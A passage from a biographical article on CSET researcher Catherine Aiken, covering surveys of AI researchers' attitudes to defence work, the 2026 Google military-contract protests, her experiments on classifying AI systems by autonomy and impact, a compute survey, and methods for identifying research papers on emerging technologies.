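The two results are compatible. About 80 percent of the conference authors worked in academia, many lived outside the United States, and one can support Google's decision without refusing all DOD money. The CSET question also did not specify the nature of the project, while everyone who knew of Maven knew it was military image analysis. Zhang and colleagues see their findings as consistent with CSET's because opposition rose in both surveys as the work came closer to combat. RAND found the same pattern. It is much better established than any single percentage,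 since it comes from comparing answers within each survey and has appeared in three different groups. However, the surveys were not fully independent, because Aiken commented on the Zhang paper and CSET supported the research.

### Google's pledge and the protests of 2026

Google's 2018 pledge no longer stands. In February 2025 the company reduced its AI principles to three broad tenets, none of which rules out weapons, and said companies should help create AI that supports national security (Google's *Responsible AI*). In April 2026 it was negotiating to supply its Gemini model for classified military work. More than 600 employees, over 20 of them directors or vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google signed an agreement, and on 1 May the Department of War, as the administration now calls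 DOD, named it among eight companies with such agreements, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

The contract allows "any lawful government purpose", according to 王's *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (2026), a Chinese account of BBC reporting. It excludes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons only where "appropriate" human oversight is missing. That leaves room for the kind of weapons work Google gave up in 2018. Google told the BBC that it reviews such contracts under its AI principles. Alex Turner, a researcher who resigned, recounts in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, insisted those principles "haven't changed".

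Others left too. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported a director's departure in June, and *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) included an interview with Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned in October. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, nearly a thousand people at the two companies signed another letter urging their employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI.

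As with the 2018 protest, nobody knows what the employees who stayed silent think. Fewer people signed the April letter than signed in 2018, which might mean that opposition has weakened or that objecting has become riskier. Liguori told the BBC that colleagues feared retaliation, while Google says its policies forbid it.

Companies may weigh DOD contracts differently than their employees do. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025), a study based on a survey and interviews, found that ethical concerns mattered less to commercial AI firms than the difficulty and cost of working for DOD.

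The 2026 contracts also make it harder for employees to act on the distinction that mattered most to Aiken's respondents. An engineer could accept the weather project and avoid the headsets because each description named the use. The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reported that employees argued in the April letter that Google cannot monitor what its models do on classified networks. People who improve a general-purpose model such as Gemini therefore can't tell whether their work will be used for disaster relief or combat.

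## From survey specialist to director of data science and research, 2020 to 2026

Aiken was still CSET's survey specialist when the DOD report came out in November 2020. A November 2021 report of hers lists her as Director of Data Science and Research, so she was promoted during those twelve months. Dewey Murdick, the founding director of data science, was running the centre by January 2022, according to CSET's staff page.

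The new post covered CSET's data as well as its surveys. In June 2024, 14 of CSET's more than 60 staff were on the data science and engineering team, according to its *Gauging impact with the Map of Science and bibliometrics* (2024). The team's main tool is the Map of Science, which clusters more than 200 million articles by the citations between them. The team maintains ten public tools and eight open datasets, CSET reports. Aiken's deputy, Ronnie Kinoshita, matches the team's projects to what the centre's analysts need.

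Aiken faced a problem of definition in both jobs. To survey AI researchers, she had to decide who qualified as one. Counting AI papers, grants or products likewise requires deciding what counts as AI.

### Sorting AI systems by autonomy and impact

Governments that regulate AI need to tell risky systems from harmless ones, and different officials should classify the same system the same way. In *Classifying AI Systems*, Aiken (2021) tested whether people could do this using classification frameworks, which are sets of characteristics that each have fixed levels. CSET developed the frameworks in discussions with the US Department of Homeland Security, which wanted one for its AI strategy, and with an expert group at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

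| Framework | Characteristics | Levels of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| A | Autonomy and impact | High, medium, low, none |
| B | Autonomy and impact | Significant, some, minimal |
| C | Autonomy and impact | Action, decision, perception |
| D | Nine, including autonomy, impact, industry and type of data | High, medium, low, none |

Aiken's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It chooses its moves without human help, so Framework A rates its autonomy as high. The result affects hardly anyone beyond the opponent, so its impact is low. A virtual assistant that guides visitors around a website gets the same two labels, while a missile defence system is high on both. A regulator could leave the first two mostly alone and concentrate on the third. But the labels describe a system's current use, and the learning method behind AlphaGo Zero could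 have a much higher impact in another setting.

The experiment ran in September and December 2020. Aiken recruited 361 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Only 13 percent said they were highly familiar with AI. The participants read short descriptions of real systems and labelled them with a randomly assigned framework, producing 1,831 classifications.

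Aiken called a label consistent if at least 65 percent of users chose the same level. She set the threshold above 50 percent so that, even with sampling error, she could be confident that more than half of users would agree. A label was accurate if at least 65 percent chose the level that experts had settled on. A label could be consistent but inaccurate. For example, 76 percent of the people who used Framework D to rate Caster, a system that predicts harmful drug interactions, gave it medium autonomy, but the experts had chosen low. Aiken considers accuracy the weaker measure because the experts sometimes disagreed and did not know everything about the systems either.

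In the first round everyone used Framework A, but only about half the participants had a table summarising it. Those without the table labelled 43 percent of characteristics correctly on average, and those with it did significantly better. The table Aiken later made for Framework C shows why a table might help. Each cell combines one level of autonomy with one level of impact and describes the result in a sentence, such as a system that "executes action that could lead to death". Users can look for the sentence that fits without remembering two sets of definitions.

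The descriptive levels in Framework C also give users something concrete to look for. Users choose between action, decision and perception autonomy by asking at what point a human takes over, whereas to rate autonomy as "high" they have to decide where high begins. A credit-scoring system has decision autonomy if it recommends whether to grant a loan but leaves the choice to a bank employee, and action autonomy if it grants the loan itself.

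Framework C did best of the three short frameworks, with 44 percent of its labels both consistent and accurate. Its users rated impact correctly 73 percent of the time and autonomy 48 percent. But the evidence for descriptive levels is weaker than the evidence for the summary table. Framework B had vaguer levels but similar individual accuracy, and even Framework C's users agreed on the autonomy of only two of the eight systems. Frameworks B and C did better on autonomy than A, but they also had shorter definitions and no "none" level, and different people tested them three months later. Any of these changes might explain the improvement.

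Some answers seem to reflect a technology's reputation more than the description given. For example, 64 percent of respondents classified one system as a fundamental risk to human rights, although it only scored the quality of face photographs for developers of facial recognition. Users were also reluctant to call any system's work non-critical, and reliably did so only for AlphaGo Zero.

Only 11 US government officials took the survey. They labelled 58 percent of characteristics correctly, compared with 52 percent for the online workers, and they too did better on impact than on autonomy. Aiken left these results out of her main findings because so few officials took part. The experiment therefore provides a good deal of evidence about how the public would use such a framework, but little about how the officials who had asked for one would use it.

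The OECD went ahead with an expanded version of Framework D, the longest of the four. It held a public consultation in June 2021, which added more than 160 classifications, and planned to launch the framework in early 2022. Framework D gives a regulator much more information about a system, and 51 percent of its labels were consistent. Using it also requires facts that outsiders seldom have. For three systems, users' answers about how the data was structured were no better than random.

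### What holds AI researchers back

CSET surveyed AI researchers again in mid-2022, this time about computing power, or "compute". Many people thought universities were falling behind companies because they could not afford enough of it, and a proposed national research resource would have cost $2.25 billion. CSET worked on the survey with the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI. Micah Musser was lead author of the 2023 report, "The Main Resource is the Human", and Aiken was one of four co-authors, according to CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*.

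*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and results in detail. The team listed 27,172 authors who had worked at US institutions, drawn from 20 leading AI journals and conferences, and found email addresses for 3,894 industry researchers. It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. If everyone in both groups was invited, about 1.3 percent completed the survey, lower than in either of Aiken's 2020 surveys. Two-thirds of those who completed it were academics.

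Ninety percent of respondents said specialised knowledge, talent or skills were very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52 percent for large amounts of compute and 51 percent for unique data. If their budget doubled, 52 percent said they would first hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy compute. Respondents had also dropped or turned down projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute.

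The wording of the questions may explain some of this gap. Few researchers would say that their project needed little skill, and the 52 percent figure for those who would hire combines two answer options. Compute also mattered more than the headline result suggests, since 76 percent had at least sometimes revised a project because they had too little of it.

The survey found no meaningful difference between academics and industry researchers in the hours of processor time their largest projects used. But an hour on an old chip counts the same as an hour on a new one, so companies may still have had far more computing power. Academics were more likely to say that their needs had grown faster than their access. Respondents who already used the most compute were the most worried about future access, and CSET warned that offering large-scale compute to everyone might widen the gap between heavy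 and light users. When asked what the government should provide, respondents chose grant funding most often, followed by compute.

These answers date from several months before the release of ChatGPT. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind such chatbots, were then the concern of a minority with unusual needs. LLMs have since become ordinary research tools. *Charting a Course for AI in Science* (Aiken, Batalis and Tananbaum, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 58 percent of researchers worldwide used AI tools in their work, up from 37 percent a year earlier. It also reports that CSET now prepares some data in weeks or days instead of months.

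This changes what the survey's central comparison means. In 2022, hiring a programmer and buying compute were two different ways to spend a budget, but in 2026 a researcher can use compute to get programming done. Talent may well remain the scarcer resource, but finding out would take a new survey with different questions. The worry about heavy users has held up better. In their essay, Aiken and her co-authors warn that uneven access to AI tools could concentrate influence among a few well-resourced researchers.

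### Finding papers on a new technology

Checking keyword search results by hand, as in the PhD survey, is impractical for a whole scientific literature, and keyword lists go out of date as researchers adopt new terms. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) presents two alternatives and applies them to more than 260 million publications from six databases.

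The first method predicts whether a paper belongs to a topic. For cybersecurity, the team used papers from arXiv, an online archive where authors tag their work by subject and editors correct the tags. The team took SPECTER, a language model already trained on scientific text, and trained it further to predict the cybersecurity tag. It then used the model to classify every English-language publication in the collection.

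The team needed a different method to identify papers on chip design and LLM development. They gave each paper's title and abstract to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and prompted it to summarize the problem and methods in one sentence. They then prompted the model to use that summary to label the paper as relevant to LLM development, to chip design and fabrication, or to neither. The researchers labelled a small set of papers by hand to refine the prompts and a larger random sample to test the results, but they did not have to train a model on thousands of labelled examples.

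| Topic | Papers found since 2010 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 507,828 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| LLM development | 58,764 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Chip design and fabrication | 1,198,381 | 0.86 | 0.73 |

Precision is the share of selected papers that belong to the topic. Recall is the share of the topic's papers that the model found. If the test papers were typical, about 102,000 of the papers labelled cybersecurity do not belong there, and the model missed about 135,000 that do. The two errors partly cancel, so the cybersecurity total is about 6 percent too low. The total for chips is about 15 percent too low. Anyone comparing countries also has to assume that the errors are equally common in each country.

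The perfect recall for LLM development is probably less impressive than it looks, because such papers are so rare that a random sample would contain only a few to find. The restriction to English is a more serious limitation for a centre that often compares the United States with China, because the models leave out work that Chinese researchers publish only in Chinese.

The second method scores how close a paper is to each of 1,108 research fields, from broad ones such as biology to narrow ones such as cryptography. For each field, the team took the text of its Wikipedia article and of the sources that the article cites. A language model turned this text into a list of 250 numbers, called an embedding, which places texts with similar vocabulary near each other. It did the same for each paper's title and abstract. If f is the field's list and p the paper's, the score is their cosine similarity:

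score = (f · p) / (|f| × |p|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results, and the bottom corrects for the lists' lengths. The score is 1 when both lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Aiken and colleagues calculated about 230 billion such scores for 207 million publications.

Each paper then gets its three highest-scoring fields at each level. The procedure works from broad fields to narrow ones, so a paper can have differential privacy, a technique for protecting personal data, as a top field only if computer science and computer security are also among its top fields. A mistake at a broad level therefore rules out the correct fields at narrower levels. The narrow fields cover only areas that CSET's experts chose, such as AI, genetics and semiconductors. Scores for different fields are not directly comparable, so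 they can't show that one paper is more relevant to biology than another is to computer science.

The team checked the field scores much less strictly than the topic labels. It confirmed that related fields, such as business and economics, had similar embeddings and that unrelated ones, such as biology and political science, did not. This shows that the embeddings relate fields sensibly, but not how often the scores put a paper in the wrong field.

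Steph Batalis, Aiken and Dunham used both methods in CSET's *Exploring AI Methods in Biology Research*, published in April 2025. News coverage of AI in biology had focused on either new drugs or the fear of biological weapons, and they wanted to know how biologists actually used it. They found more than 29,000 papers on AI since 2010 in ten areas of biology. The tasks mentioned most were classification, diagnosis and segmentation (dividing an image, such as a medical scan, into its parts). They concluded that biologists mostly use AI for steady progress on old problems. A ranking of common uses doesn't address the fear of weapons, though, because a dangerous use could be extremely rare and the people behind it would be unlikely to publish.

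### Measuring progress, and using AI to do it

Aiken gave her own views on measurement when she addressed a committee that advises the US government on AI, in 2022 or early 2023 judging by the order of CSET's list of her work. In *Catherine Aiken's Testimony Before the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, she argued that the usual measures of AI progress had come to define it. Papers, citations, benchmark scores, patents and investment are useful, and CSET relies on them, but she called them "just steps along the path". In her view, a country ultimately wants AI research to bring prosperity, security and benefits to society, so it should also measure what happens after publication.

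Agencies, companies and research teams had no common standard for what counts as AI, so even counting federal grants for AI research required custom methods. She first asked agencies to publish their grants on a shared dashboard. She then proposed measures of how AI spreads and how well organisations manage it. These included activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, reports of AI incidents, surveys of companies and the public, the number of audits, and the career preferences of AI workers, which her PhD survey had covered.

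Aiken's own objection applies to several of these proposals. The number of audits or training certificates is easy to raise without making any system safer or any worker more capable, and an agency that reports such numbers might come to treat them as the goal. Surveys and incident reports come closer to measuring the consequences she cares about, but their results again depend on who answers and who reports. Aiken accepted that her approach would need many kinds of evidence, including qualitative research.

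By 2025 Aiken had turned to how scientists use AI. In March, CSET and the nonprofit Open Research Community Accelerator held a workshop, supported by the National Science Foundation, with more than 30 experts on open science, AI and metascience, the study of how research works. Aiken was first author of the June report on it, *Opportunities in Open Science, Metascience, and Artificial Intelligence*. Participants described trying AI-written consent forms for clinical trials, which raised doubts about accuracy and about who would be responsible for mistakes. Others had used LLMs to remove identifying details from patient data and encountered bias. Some wondered whether researchers would stop thinking through their work altogether.

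In their 2026 essay, Aiken and colleagues draw on these worries to argue that science needs "speed bumps", meaning time to debate what AI should do in research as well as what it can do. Only 27 percent of researchers in the 2025 survey felt adequately trained in AI tools, and only 22 percent of those in the United States expected the tools to improve the quality of their work. Aiken and colleagues blame pressure to publish and funding that favours AI for pushing people to adopt tools they don't understand. In an example close to Aiken's old job, they warn that AI interviewers can now question people at a scale no human team could match, which raises serious concerns about research ethics.

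The authors do not oppose using AI, and they present their own work as an example of careful use. LLMs extract and clean the data behind the Map of Science, while staff choose the data and check the results. The authors concede that results are hard to check when a task has no answer key, a problem Aiken had already faced when her experts disagreed about AlphaGo Zero and the other systems. The essay is weakest in its recommendations, because regular forums and more research on how scientists use AI would not change researchers' need to publish to keep their jobs.

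According to CSET's *Wikipedia-based AI model reveals the 100 technologies to watch* (2026), Aiken commented in *Nature* in April 2026 on Cosmos 1.0, a dataset that uses Wikipedia to identify 100 fast-rising technologies.

Her team's main work in 2026 is Project ATLAS, which CSET's *Letter from the Director* describes as the centre's newest initiative. CSET's *Project Atlas* describes plans for a map of patents to accompany the Map of Science, LLM-based methods for summarising research and predicting which areas will grow, and new measures of how science is applied. On 28 May 2026 Aiken and Kinoshita asked 16 experts from government, industry, universities and nonprofits how to connect papers with patents, the subject of their September report. Such links would let CSET follow an idea beyond publication, as Aiken had urged in her testimony. They would not show whether anyone uses the invention,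 since many patents never lead to a product.
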